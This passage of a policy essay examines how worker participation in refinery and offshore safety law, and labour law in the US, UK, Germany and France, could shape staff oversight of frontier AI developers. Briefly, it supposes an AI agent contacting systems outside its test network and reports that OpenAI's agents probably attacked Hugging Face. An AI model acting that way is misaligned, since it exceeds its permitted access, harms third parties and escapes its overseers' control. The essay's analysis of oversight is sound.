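At about 3:50 p.m. on the day of the fire, an operator found a puddle under the pipe, which was dripping about 40 times a minute. No valve could cut off that section from the rest of the unit. About 40 employees gathered over the next few hours. Inspectors told them that recent measurements showed the pipe would last until 2016, so the group assumed that the fault was local and decided to strip off the insulation to find it. Some firefighters thought the oil was at about 130°F, but it was close to 640°F.

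A small fire broke out as they worked. They put it out and used fire hoses to knock off more insulation, and the leak became a spray. Managers then ordered a shutdown, which takes hours. The vapour ignited at 6:33 p.m.

Every employee had stop-work authority, the right to halt work that seemed unsafe. Several were uneasy and some recommended shutting down the unit, but they left the decision to the managers present. One employee suggested stopping to reconsider and was told the job was an emergency. He told investigators that he gave up because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

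The refinery had reason to expect this. In a 2008 survey, 95% of its operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop any unsafe work they saw, but only 68% said they would do it. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get someone into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. The Board also reports that willingness to stop unsafe work fell significantly among managers and engineers, from 77% to 64%. That finding is less certain because only 47 of them answered in 2008. On a standard comparison of the two samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

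Richmond's employees did use their authority in simpler situations, such as bad weather or missing protective equipment. That authority failed when they would have had to shut down a whole unit against the view of the group. The Board had seen the same problem after a 1999 fire that killed four people at the Tosco refinery in nearby Martinez, where managers said workers should have stopped the job. The Board concluded that companies should decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, so that nobody has to persuade the others during an emergency. Chevron has since adopted a procedure under which a similar leak would require a shutdown.

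AI developers could apply the same lesson to internal testing. If the plan requires staff to end a test whenever an AI agent contacts a system outside the test network, the engineer on duty only has to establish that the contact happened, without having to persuade her managers that the agent is dangerous.

### From consultation to written reasons

OSHA's 1992 process safety rule covers sites that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It requires the employer to write a plan for employee participation, consult employees and their representatives about hazard studies and other parts of its safety programme, and let them see the results. In a hazard study, a team goes through a process step by step to identify what could fail and what would happen next. The team must include someone with experience of the process.

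People disagree about how much California's rules require refiners to consult workers. In *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*, the United Steelworkers argues that managers must develop safety procedures together with workers. By contrast, a lawyer cited by the union thought refiners need only let workers comment on proposals and could ignore what they said.

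Before the Richmond fire, California already required employers to include knowledgeable operating employees in hazard studies. But Chevron's study teams had no formal method for finding corrosion, and they identified this type of corrosion only if a member happened to know about it, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017). Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, notes that managers had not acted on five separate reports by the company's own experts and that the state's rule did not require them to.

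The state's stricter rule for refineries, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, took effect in October 2017. It requires the hazard team to include at least one operating employee who works in the unit or trains people there. If there is a union, it may choose the employees who take part; otherwise, the employer must consult employees on how to select representatives. Participants can see all relevant documents, including trade secrets, but the employer may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

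For serious hazards, a team must look first for ways to eliminate the danger, then to reduce it, and only then to control it with alarms and procedures. For example, replacing a corroding pipe with resistant steel ranks above inspecting the old one more often.

The employer then must respond to each recommendation. It may reject one only by showing in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, that the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety, or that it is infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. The employer may also substitute a measure that protects people at least as well. Before making a final decision, it must invite the team's comments and keep a record of them.

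For each accepted recommendation, the employer names a person responsible and sets a completion date. Work that needs a shutdown must normally happen during the next scheduled one, and most other work must be finished within 30 months. If the employer misses the deadline, it must have temporary safeguards in place until the work is done.

If this rule had applied in 2002 and a hazard team had adopted the inspector's recommendation, the company could not have refused it just because existing data showed no urgent problem, as its planning team did. It would have had to show that the inspector was wrong, that a new pipe was infeasible or that another measure was as good. Otherwise, it would normally have had to replace the pipe in 2007, five years before the fire. But the rule covers only recommendations from formal reviews, so an employee who acts alone must first persuade a team.

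This gives workers more influence than consultation would, but less than negotiation would. Management doesn't need anyone's agreement, but it can refuse only for certain reasons, and the regulator can demand to see all the paperwork.

The rule also divides stop-work authority into three parts. Any employee or contractor may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. Any of them may also recommend shutting down a process, and the employer must record the recommendation. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown. Under this rule, the employees at Richmond who wanted to shut down the unit would have left a written record, but they would still have needed someone else to order the shutdown.

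Oil companies challenged the rule in court. The state has since proposed to narrow who can represent workers. Under the current definition, representatives may include officials of a local or international union. The California Department of Industrial Relations' 2025 draft of *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* would require the representative to be an employee at the site. An on-site employee knows the equipment, but a union's safety specialist may have seen the same fault elsewhere and does not depend on that employer for a job.

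### Contra Costa County's filed plans

Contra Costa County, which includes Richmond, adopted an Industrial Safety Ordinance in the late 1990s in response to accidents at local refineries and chemical plants. The ordinance covers sites in areas without a city government, and Richmond has its own version. The county ordinance is closer than OSHA's rule to the full proposal for AI developers because each company files its safety plan with a public authority that audits the site.

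The company must update the plan every three years and report its accidents every year. According to Contra Costa Health Services' *California Accidental Release Prevention (CalARP) Program*, the county's engineers review each plan, decide whether it is complete, audit the site at least once every three years and check whether the company has dealt with their findings. After a major accident, the company must submit an investigation of the root causes. Contra Costa County's *Chapter 450-8 Risk Management* has sections on a public information bank, a hazardous materials ombudsperson, penalties and a yearly review of how well the ordinance is working.

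Contra Costa County has six full-time engineers for this work. Presentation notes by Contra Costa Health list 41 sites under the wider state programme and eight under the county and Richmond ordinances. The 41 sites work out to about seven per engineer, which allows far closer supervision than Spain's labour inspectors can give to equality plans.

Even so, the refinery burned while Richmond's ordinance was in force. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* for the county describes a serious gap in local oversight of the kind of corrosion that destroyed the pipe. The authorities also failed to follow up on employees' reports. The county added a requirement to survey safety culture in 2006, but Richmond did not adopt it until February 2013, six months after the fire. Chevron had carried out surveys before they were required. They revealed a reluctance to stop work, but the regulator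 did not make Chevron fix it.

The county reports major accidents every year, but comparing the counts before and after the ordinance cannot show much about its effect. Suppose eight sites together had one major accident a year before the ordinance. Over the next five years, there would be a 12% chance of two accidents or fewer even if the ordinance changed nothing, and an 11% chance of five or more, no fewer than before, even if it halved the risk. Federal rules on chemical accidents also changed during the 1990s, so a real fall might have had another cause. A simple count would also treat the Richmond fire the same as a release that sent nobody to hospital.

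After the fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended a committee with members from the regulator, the company, the workforce and the community. The committee would choose an outside expert to survey the refinery's safety culture and would make sure the company acted on the results, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* on the recommendation. Under guidance from Contra Costa Health (2024), companies instead present a summary of their results to a joint meeting of two county bodies. That lets outsiders question the company but gives them no control over the survey.

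The proposed committee would be a useful model for AI because it would let neighbours speak for themselves instead of relying on employees to represent them. A similar body at an AI developer could include members of the public alongside the elected staff. This would partly answer the objection that staff own shares while the public bears the risk.

### Elected representatives on oil platforms

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed most of the people on board. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha after the first explosion, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop production on their own authority. These managers were the most senior people on their platforms, yet they had the same difficulty as the Richmond employees.

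After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain required each offshore operator to prepare a safety case and have the regulator accept it before operating. Offshore workers elect safety representatives, whether or not they belong to a union, and the operator must consult these representatives when it prepares or revises the case. The operator can still submit a case that the representatives dislike, but the regulator can refuse to let the platform operate.

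A safety case requires more of a company than a plan does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise. A developer could comply with the 72-hour clause just by running the test for 72 hours. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why 72 hours was long enough to find the dangers that matter.

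There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical research on whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence because they are hard to write well and hard to review. If the effect of a safety case is uncertain, so is the contribution of the representatives who comment on it. In the five British chemical cases described earlier, representatives did less than the regulations intended, and a right to comment on a long technical document could easily become a formality too.

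### What changes at an AI developer

Workers at Richmond had as much reason as the neighbours to want the pipe kept in good condition, since nineteen employees were caught in the vapour cloud. The Richmond evidence therefore cannot show whether AI staff would press as hard for a precaution that mainly protected outsiders.

The hazards of AI are also less certain. Chevron's specialists knew how sulphur thins a pipe, where to look and which steel would prevent it. An operator without a degree in metallurgy could have asked whether anyone had measured the section. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Their sketch of an AI safety case treats risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. No worker representative could check that figure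 from experience on the job, but she could check simpler things, such as whether the live monitoring described in the safety case was switched on.

A refinery operator may run the same unit for years, while an AI researcher may have had a new model for only a few days. California's requirement that the team include someone with experience of the process would therefore mean less at an AI developer. But AI researchers design and test the systems they work on, which makes them more like Chevron's metallurgists than its operators. At Richmond, those specialists had the most important knowledge but little authority over the budget. This supports reserving seats for technical staff, as in the design described earlier.

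California's written-reasons rule would be the easiest part to copy, because it works even if staff have no union. If the team running the 72-hour test recommended another week of testing, management could not refuse just because of the cost of the delay. It would have to grant the week unless it could show in writing that the team had made a factual error, that the extra week was infeasible or unrelated to safety, or that another measure, such as giving the model to 30 closely monitored engineers, was at least as safe.

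The developer might reply, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, that less careful rivals would take the lead. A refinery can't make that argument, because Chevron's neighbours are no safer if Chevron replaces its pipe after Shell does. Legislators would have to decide whether the argument counts as a safety reason. If it does, a developer could use it against almost any recommendation, so legislators should at least require evidence about the particular rival and model.

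California's deadlines of up to 30 months would be far too long for AI. The law could instead keep the model restricted until management answered in writing, as with the default rule suggested earlier for developers without an agreed plan. That would give the company a reason to answer within hours.

A refinery's managers can shut down a leaking unit, even if it takes hours, and the unit stays where it is. A developer can quickly cut off its employees' access to a model, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or undo what an agent has already done on another company's computers. In comparing AI with other industries, Stix and colleagues concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because the harm from these can spread quickly and be hard to reverse. For such dangers, a right to stop work matters most before a model gets wide access or an internet connection. Workers can see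 a leaking pipe, but OpenAI learned that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, when employees had nothing left to stop.

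## Can labour law cover risks to the public?

When California let refinery unions choose who takes part in safety reviews, the oil industry sued, arguing that only federal labour law can give unions such rights. That law deals mainly with pay and working conditions and gives American staff little say over dangers to other people. Britain, Germany and France give workers more say, but none gives their representatives a general veto over risks to the public.

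Suppose staff at a frontier developer demand that nobody inside the company use a new model until an outside body has tested it. This demand mainly protects the public, but it also affects the tools that staff work with. Their legal rights depend largely on which of these two effects a court emphasises.

### Labour law and safety law

| | US labour law | US workplace safety law | California SB 53 |
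|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it protects** | Employees, but not managers, supervisors or independent contractors | Employees | The public |
| **What it covers** | Pay, hours and other conditions of employment | Hazards at work | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| **Who may enforce it** | The labour board's general counsel, after someone files a charge | Government inspectors, whom any employee may call | The state Attorney General |
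| **What remedy follows** | An order to bargain or to reinstate a worker with back pay, but no fine | An order to remove the hazard, and a fine | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

An engineer can bargain through her union about her own working conditions and call an inspector about a hazard to herself or her colleagues. But the demand for worker involvement arises from dangers to the public. For these dangers, staff can report a breach but have no part in writing the rules. To gain a say, they have to present a public danger as a working condition or persuade legislators to put worker representation into a safety law.

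### What an American union can bargain about

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", known as the mandatory subjects of bargaining. These include safety on the job, according to a 1997 appeals court ruling cited by the Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

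The leading case on the limits of the duty to bargain is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of this decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. For management decisions that substantially affect whether people keep their jobs, an employer must bargain only if the benefit of bargaining to labour relations outweighs its burden on the business.

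Some other decisions affect employment only indirectly, so an employer need not bargain over them. The law firm Cullen and Dykman's *My employer closed my office, where's my union representatives* lists "product type and design" among these. A developer would say that the decision to test a model is part of designing its product.

If the staff base their demand on the risk that an untested model might help someone make a biological weapon, the company can probably refuse to discuss it. They have a better case if they argue that the model runs code through their accounts and that managers may blame them for any damage, because that concerns the tools and rules of their own jobs. They could also bargain over testers' hours, or over a guarantee against punishing testers who recommend delay. The company would reply that even these talks could slow a release, and the court in 1981 gave weight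 to management's need for speed and secrecy.

If the outside test is a mandatory subject of bargaining, the company cannot change its existing practice until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it may impose its last offer. This is the weakest of the deadlock rules described earlier, and it helps a union more in defending an existing 72-hour test than in seeking a new one. If the test is not a mandatory subject, the union may still propose it, but the company can refuse to discuss it, and the union would break the law by refusing to sign a contract that leaves it out. If the contract includes outside testing, an arbitrator or a court can enforce it.

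### Which staff the law covers

In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the professors at a private university were managers and had no right to make their employer bargain. The professors effectively decided what the university taught, whom it admitted and how it graded students. The court distinguished them from professionals who only carry out assigned projects.

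At Anthropic, the staff who tested Claude Mythos Preview would probably keep their bargaining rights, but the research leaders who approved its internal use probably would not. If a plan gave the testers the final decision, the company could argue that they now made its policy and had become managers too. A union veto carries less of this risk because union representatives act for the employees, not the company.

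Supervisors have no bargaining rights either. The term covers anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. Leading a project does not automatically make someone a supervisor, but many senior researchers also run teams. A union could therefore be unable to represent some of the people who know most about a model.

### Petitions, strikes and replacements

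Employees do not need a union to act together. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed an anti-union clause in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court ruled that the law protected them even though their employer controlled neither matter, because both affected their interests as employees. It added that at some point the connection to those interests becomes too weak for protection.

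A petition for outside testing is legally safer if it mentions the engineers' accounts and their risk of being disciplined than if it mentions only pandemics. How the signers describe the product also matters. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A leaflet that called a new model a menace without mentioning working conditions would look similar.

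If the staff strike, the company may hire permanent replacements under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). Strikers remain employees but may have to wait for a vacancy to return. But if they strike because the company has broken labour law, it must give them their jobs back. So if outside testing is a mandatory subject of bargaining and the company unlawfully refuses to discuss it, a strike over the refusal has strong protection. If the strike concerns only a danger to the public, the company may be able to dismiss everyone who takes part.

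Replacing experienced workers can be dangerous. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reports that the oil company Marathon locked out its workers and did not properly train all of their replacements. The state said this exposed the replacements to potentially deadly hazards. An AI developer that replaced its monitoring staff during a strike might create the kind of danger the strikers had warned about.

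### When a company sets up its own committee

A developer might prefer to create a safety committee itself. American law restricts this, because employers in the 1930s used company unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. In *Electromation* (1992), the labour board ruled against a non-union manufacturer that had set up committees of managers and workers to discuss issues such as absences and pay. The committees counted as labour organisations because they dealt with management over working conditions, and the company unlawfully dominated them by choosing their topics and structure. A year later the board applied the same reasoning to safety committees at the chemical company DuPont.

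The ban covers only committees that deal with the employer over pay, working conditions and similar subjects. If outside testing is purely a matter of product design, a company-run committee may discuss it. A developer that could refuse to bargain with a union over testing on that ground could therefore also set up a committee on testing and choose its members.

A committee with authority to make decisions may also be lawful. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the board accepted employee committees at a can factory because they exercised authority that management had delegated to them, including some power to stop production, rather than making proposals to management. A developer could similarly let a staff committee decide when an outside test is complete, but its members might then count as managers under *Yeshiva*.

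### The labour board in 2026

The National Labor Relations Board interprets these rules, but for most of 2025 it lacked the three members the law requires to decide cases. President Trump dismissed one member in January, leaving two. The Senate confirmed two Republicans in December. The term of the third member, the Democrat David Prouty, ran only until 27 August 2026, and without a successor the board again has only two members.

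The board traditionally overturns a precedent only with three votes in favour, so its two Republican members could not overturn *Electromation* alone. Regional officials can hold elections and investigate charges when the board is short of members. But a company that refuses to bargain can ask the full board to review the case, and if the board cannot act, the delay favours the company.

States cannot easily replace a weak federal labour board, because federal law displaces most state laws on the same subject. In 2025, New York and California passed laws that would have let state agencies handle some disputes in the board's place. The board sued both states. That November, a federal judge temporarily blocked New York's law in a case that Amazon had brought.

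### The oil industry's case against California

The Western States Petroleum Association based the refinery suit on two branches of this displacement doctrine, called pre-emption. Under the first, a state may not regulate conduct that federal labour law arguably protects or prohibits. Under the second, it may not regulate conduct that Congress meant to leave to "the free play of economic forces", meaning the bargaining strength of each side.

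The association said California had done both by letting unions choose who joined safety reviews and demand safety documents. It argued that unions could use this power to win unrelated concessions in contract talks. It also objected that representatives at non-union refineries had to be qualified and work on site, while a union could send almost anyone.

Its members had a concrete grievance. According to the United Steelworkers, within ten months of the rule taking effect, California was seeking over $100,000 in fines from four refineries for failing to involve workers.

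A state law that required AI developers to negotiate safety plans would face a similar challenge. If a court classified outside testing as a mandatory subject of bargaining, the developer could point out that federal law already governs how employers and unions bargain over it. If the court did not, the developer could argue that Congress left employers free to refuse to bargain over it.

The state's best answer is that it may set minimum standards. In *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required health insurance to cover mental illness, although unions bargain over health insurance. The law set the same minimum for everyone and did not interfere with the bargaining process. By that reasoning, a state could require an outside test before internal use, but it would have a much weaker case if it ordered the developer to agree with a union on the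 test's length.

No court decided whether the refinery rule was valid. In its federal suit, the association challenged the rule only to the extent that it required union involvement or gave unions rights. Even a complete victory would have left much of the rule in place, including the duty to justify in writing any rejection of a hazard team's recommendation. According to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action*, the association claimed in its second suit, in state court, that the rule was unclear, unnecessary and inconsistent with state law.

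### A settlement and its reversal

The industry and the state settled both cases in September 2024. Union leaders and community groups took no part in the talks, according to Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*. The United Steelworkers had joined both lawsuits to defend the rule, but it was not a party to the agreement.

The *Settlement Agreement* (2025) required Cal/OSHA to propose and support a weaker text. Besides limiting representatives to on-site employees, as described earlier, this text reduced the employer's duty of "effective participation" to minimal consultation. An employer could satisfy it by giving notice of a safety review and considering what the participants said. The employer would not have to wait for a representative who failed to appear, or accept anyone's recommendation.

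California has two sets of refinery safety rules, and the agencies responsible for them made different decisions about amending them. The state's Environmental Protection Agency finalised its amendments in 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, 2026). The board that sets workplace safety standards was free to reject its own package, and did so unanimously on 18 September (Gruenberg, *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, 2026). Gruenberg, who writes for a labour newspaper, says that the deal would have barred union representatives and other workers from the reviews. This overstates the agreed text, which would still have let on-site employees take part.

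The dispute could continue after the vote, because the agreement lets the industry sue again if the new rules differ from the agreed text. The agreement also pauses most legal deadlines until September 2028. A union-backed bill, SB 966, would have written the workers' rights into statute. The oil industry opposed it, as did the governor's Department of Finance, which worried about further lawsuits. An Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on 31 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026). Passing it would not have removed the pre-emption problem, because federal law overrides both state statutes and regulations.

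Nine years after the rule took effect, nobody knows whether a court would uphold its union provisions. In that time, the threat of a ruling alone led one agency to weaken its text. An AI developer could use the same threat to weaken a negotiated plan.

### New York's safety committees

New York's version gives employers fewer grounds to sue. Under the state's HERO Act of 2021, employees at private companies with at least ten staff may set up a workplace safety committee. Ordinary employees must hold at least two-thirds of the seats. They choose their own members, or their union does if they have one, and the employer may not interfere. These rules should keep the committee from violating the ban on company-dominated bodies.

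The committee's powers are modest. It can raise concerns that the employer must answer, review safety policies, and take part in government inspections. The employer has to allow paid meetings only once a quarter, for up to two hours. It does not have to follow the committee's advice or disclose its trade secrets, as California's refiners must.

The HERO Act allows the committee to review workplace policies that the employer adopts in response to any health or safety law. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, staff could argue that a frontier developer's safety plan is such a policy. The developer would reply that the HERO Act concerns safety at work, and it might win. But a request to review the plan would take staff little effort and would test whether an ordinary workplace committee can discuss a danger to the public.

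Another federal statute could restrict state rules. Where a federal workplace safety standard exists, a state may regulate the same issue only through a federally approved plan. California's plan covers private companies, while New York's covers only public employees. No federal workplace standard deals with frontier AI, so the statute is a weaker objection to state rules on AI than to state rules on chemicals.

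### Britain's duty to outsiders

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their business does not expose people who do not work for them to health or safety risks.

Prosecutors can bring a case even if no one has been hurt. The Science Museum in London was convicted because its cooling system could have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease into the street. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, ruling that a possibility of danger was enough. The defendant, not the prosecutor, must prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable.

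Courts judge practicability by comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it would remove, and an employer may omit the precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that risk. This is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition of adequate safeguards. If the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example prevented deaths and injuries, a British employer would have to adopt it, although the American test does not require it. Section 3 does not cover purely financial damage, so it would not apply to a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts.

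Workers' representatives do not share this broad duty. Where an employer recognises a union, the union's safety representatives can investigate hazards, inspect the workplace and speak to government inspectors. The employer must consult them in good time about new technology, but only about its consequences for the employees they represent. Where there is no recognised union, the employer must consult staff directly or through elected representatives.

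Google DeepMind's staff in London could therefore demand consultation over how a new coding model affects their own safety, but not over its risks to the public. They could report those risks to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. Its inspectors could issue a notice prohibiting internal use of the model if they believed that use created a risk of serious injury. Evidence would be hard to find, since an inspector would have to explain how an untested model could injure someone.

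### Co-decision in Germany

German works councils have the strongest formal powers of the three countries. The Works Constitution Act lists subjects on which the employer cannot act without the council's consent. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

The list includes rules that protect employees' health but not rules that protect public safety. It also includes the introduction of technical systems that monitor employees, which German courts take to mean any system that can record their behaviour or performance. An internal AI coding tool that logs each employee's requests would normally qualify. The works council could then withhold consent until it had an agreement about the tool.

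A works council's claim to a say over an AI tool depends heavily on whether the employer logs how staff use it. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A frontier developer, by contrast, needs detailed logs to catch misuse of an unreleased model, and closer monitoring of internal use strengthens the council's claim.

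A council could ask for outside testing as part of such an agreement. But the conciliation committee can rule only on monitoring, not on public risks such as pandemics, and German lawyers disagree over how far a council may trade its consent on one subject for concessions on another. The council's safest argument would be that an independent test is needed to judge what the tool records and what it does under an employee's name.

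Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess the introduction of AI, so the employer cannot dispute the need for one. Councils must also support environmental protection at the workplace, and they can sign voluntary agreements on it. Their consent covers only German sites, so a works council in Munich could delay the use of a model there while colleagues in San Francisco used it.

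### Alerts and consultation in France

French law deals with danger to the public most directly. Since 2013, employees have had to alert their employer if they believe in good faith that the company's products or manufacturing processes seriously threaten public health or the environment. A member of the elected staff committee who learns of such a threat must also alert the employer. The employer then has to examine the problem with that member and report what it will do. If they disagree, or nothing happens within a month, the member can take the matter to the prefect, the national government's local official.

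A French representative has a right to report, as an American whistleblower does, but also has a recognised role in the investigation. However, she cannot stop the work, and the law does not require the prefect to stop it. Courts would also have to decide whether a trained model that has not been sold is a "product". A cyberattack that harmed nobody's health would probably not be covered.

Consultation may be a faster way to delay internal use. Employers with at least 50 staff must consult the elected committee before they introduce important new technology. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had let employees pilot them before the consultation ended.

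The French developer Mistral could face a similar order if it gave staff a powerful new model without consulting them. The committee could ask its expert to examine any outside test and publish a critical opinion. Once the consultation period ended, management could still go ahead over the committee's objections.

### Proposals for reform

In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders set out the current American labour agenda. The Economic Policy Institute produced the brief with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation. Poydock and Sanders argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. They want Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the PRO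 Act.

The PRO Act would ban the permanent replacement of strikers, narrow the definition of a supervisor and introduce fines for breaking labour law. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, they would go to mediation and then to binding arbitration. For first contracts, this would replace the rule that lets an employer impose its last offer. A separate bipartisan bill, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, contains a similar arbitration rule.

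Neither bill would make dangers to the public a mandatory subject of bargaining. Staff at a frontier developer could form a union more easily and strike with less fear, but the company could still say that outside testing was a matter of product design. The Economic Policy Institute is mainly concerned with employers that deploy AI, where this gap matters less.

In 2020, Harvard Law School's Clean Slate for Worker Power project proposed letting unions bargain over any subject that matters to workers and that the employer controls, including the company's effects on communities and the environment. Under that rule, a developer would have to discuss outside testing even if staff cited only risks to the public. The rule would also cover many other subjects, such as military contracts, so employers would resist it strongly.

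Some Republicans have instead wanted to relax the ban on company-run committees. President Clinton vetoed a bill to do this, the TEAM Act, in 1996. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Jim Banks revived the idea in 2022 and also proposed giving an employee representative a non-voting seat on the boards of large companies. Relaxing the ban would make it legally safer for a developer to set up a staff safety committee, but the company could shape or dissolve it.

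### A route for each country

In the United States, the safest route is a federal AI safety statute that creates its own elected staff body. Congress can override its own labour law, so the statute would not be pre-empted. The statute could give a vote to senior researchers, who might be excluded under *Yeshiva*, and specify that a company can pay for the body without unlawfully dominating it. The FRONTIER Act already has a regulator that could settle deadlocks. Without such a statute, staff can bargain over the parts of a safety plan that affect their own work, and a willing developer can agree to the rest by contract.

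States should avoid ordering developers to bargain with unions. They can instead require the outside test directly, let all staff elect an advisory committee, and make management answer its recommendations in writing. The regulator, not the union, would decide whether the answers were good enough. Such a law would give staff less power than requiring a signature on the plan would, but it would be closer to the minimum standards that courts have upheld.

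Britain could build on its existing safety law. Ministers can make detailed regulations under the 1974 act, and safety-case rules like those for oil platforms would extend worker consultation at frontier developers to the risks that section 3 covers. Parliament would probably have to legislate to turn consultation into negotiation.

Germany has the best system for making a plan binding, because its conciliation committee can resolve a deadlock without a strike. Works councils can already use their rights over monitoring to negotiate parts of a plan. To cover risks to the public fully, Parliament would need to add the safety of advanced AI models to the subjects of co-decision. The committee would also need a neutral chair who could judge tests of those models.

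France could add safety plans to the subjects that companies must regularly negotiate with their unions, which already include pay and equality between women and men. But when talks about equality fail, the employer must draw up its own plan, so management's text prevails. A French AI law would need a stronger rule for failed talks, such as the default ban on wide internal use suggested earlier.

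## What makes companies follow their plans?

A developer could agree on a plan with its staff, sign it and then ignore it. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from American workplaces, where researchers have compared companies that were required to have a plan with companies that were not, and have studied what changed after inspections.

### Planning duties and toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, fourteen American states made manufacturers review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce the risk. The companies set their own goals, as frontier developers now do. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to write a plan cut their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. In *Management-Based Strategies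 for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds greater than at comparable plants.

A separate study, Bui's *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (2011), covered a wider range of state programmes, which included free technical advice, grants, awards and penalties for failing to report. The 7,157 plants in the study released an average of about 252,000 pounds a year. Average releases fell by about 12% after a state adopted a programme. The fall was 24% in states that acted early and 5% in states that acted late.

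Advice and training for companies achieved the most. Penalties for failing to report mostly had no effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Bui argues that the penalties failed because regulators could not check the figures companies sent.

This problem also weakens the evidence that planning works, because both studies measured pollution from companies' own reports. A plant that under-reported its releases would look the same as one that had cleaned up. Bui found that reported releases tended to rise where states charged filing fees, and she thinks companies may have changed how they reported rather than how much they polluted. A developer's statement that it ran its full 72-hour test is also a self-report. A penalty for lying about the test would do little unless the regulator could compare the statement with the access logs.

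Other planning schemes achieved less. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme, launched in 1998, that attracted about 300 metal-finishing companies. Members reported less pollution, but many of their improvements predated the programme. An AI developer could likewise fill its plan with tests it already ran, so perfect compliance would not show that the law had changed anything. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved significantly after the US Environmental Protection Agency set a public goal for it. Coglianese and Nash summarise research by Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson that attributes much of this improvement to the enforcement actions that accompanied the goal.

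### California's written safety programmes

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries. The programme must name the people responsible and explain how the company will find and correct hazards, investigate injuries and train staff. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested whether this requirement made workplaces safer. The figures below are provisional because they come from the study's October 2011 draft, which had not yet been through RAND's formal review.

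Inspectors found a breach of the programme rule in about a quarter of the state's safety inspections. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, they cited only the general duty to have an effective written programme. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the document existed.

The written plan was a poor indicator of danger. Employers cited only for breaking the general duty had better safety records, on two of three measures, than employers with no breach. Employers that failed to train their staff or investigate accidents had worse records.

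When inspectors cited an employer for failing at a specific task, such as training, its injury rate fell by an average of 22% the following year. This figure excludes inspections that followed an accident, because injuries might have fallen anyway in those cases. The most consistent result was for inadequate training, where injury rates fell by 44% after citations. Injuries did not fall when inspectors cited only the general duty.

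The 22% figure is uncertain. A second set of injury data showed no effect, although many employers had failed to report to it. Inspectors also did not cite companies at random, so the cited companies may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Inspectors cited the specific tasks in only about 5% of inspections, too few to have much effect across the state. California's rate of workplace deaths did not improve relative to other states after the rule took effect. Mendeloff called the safety effects "real, but not very large", according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*.

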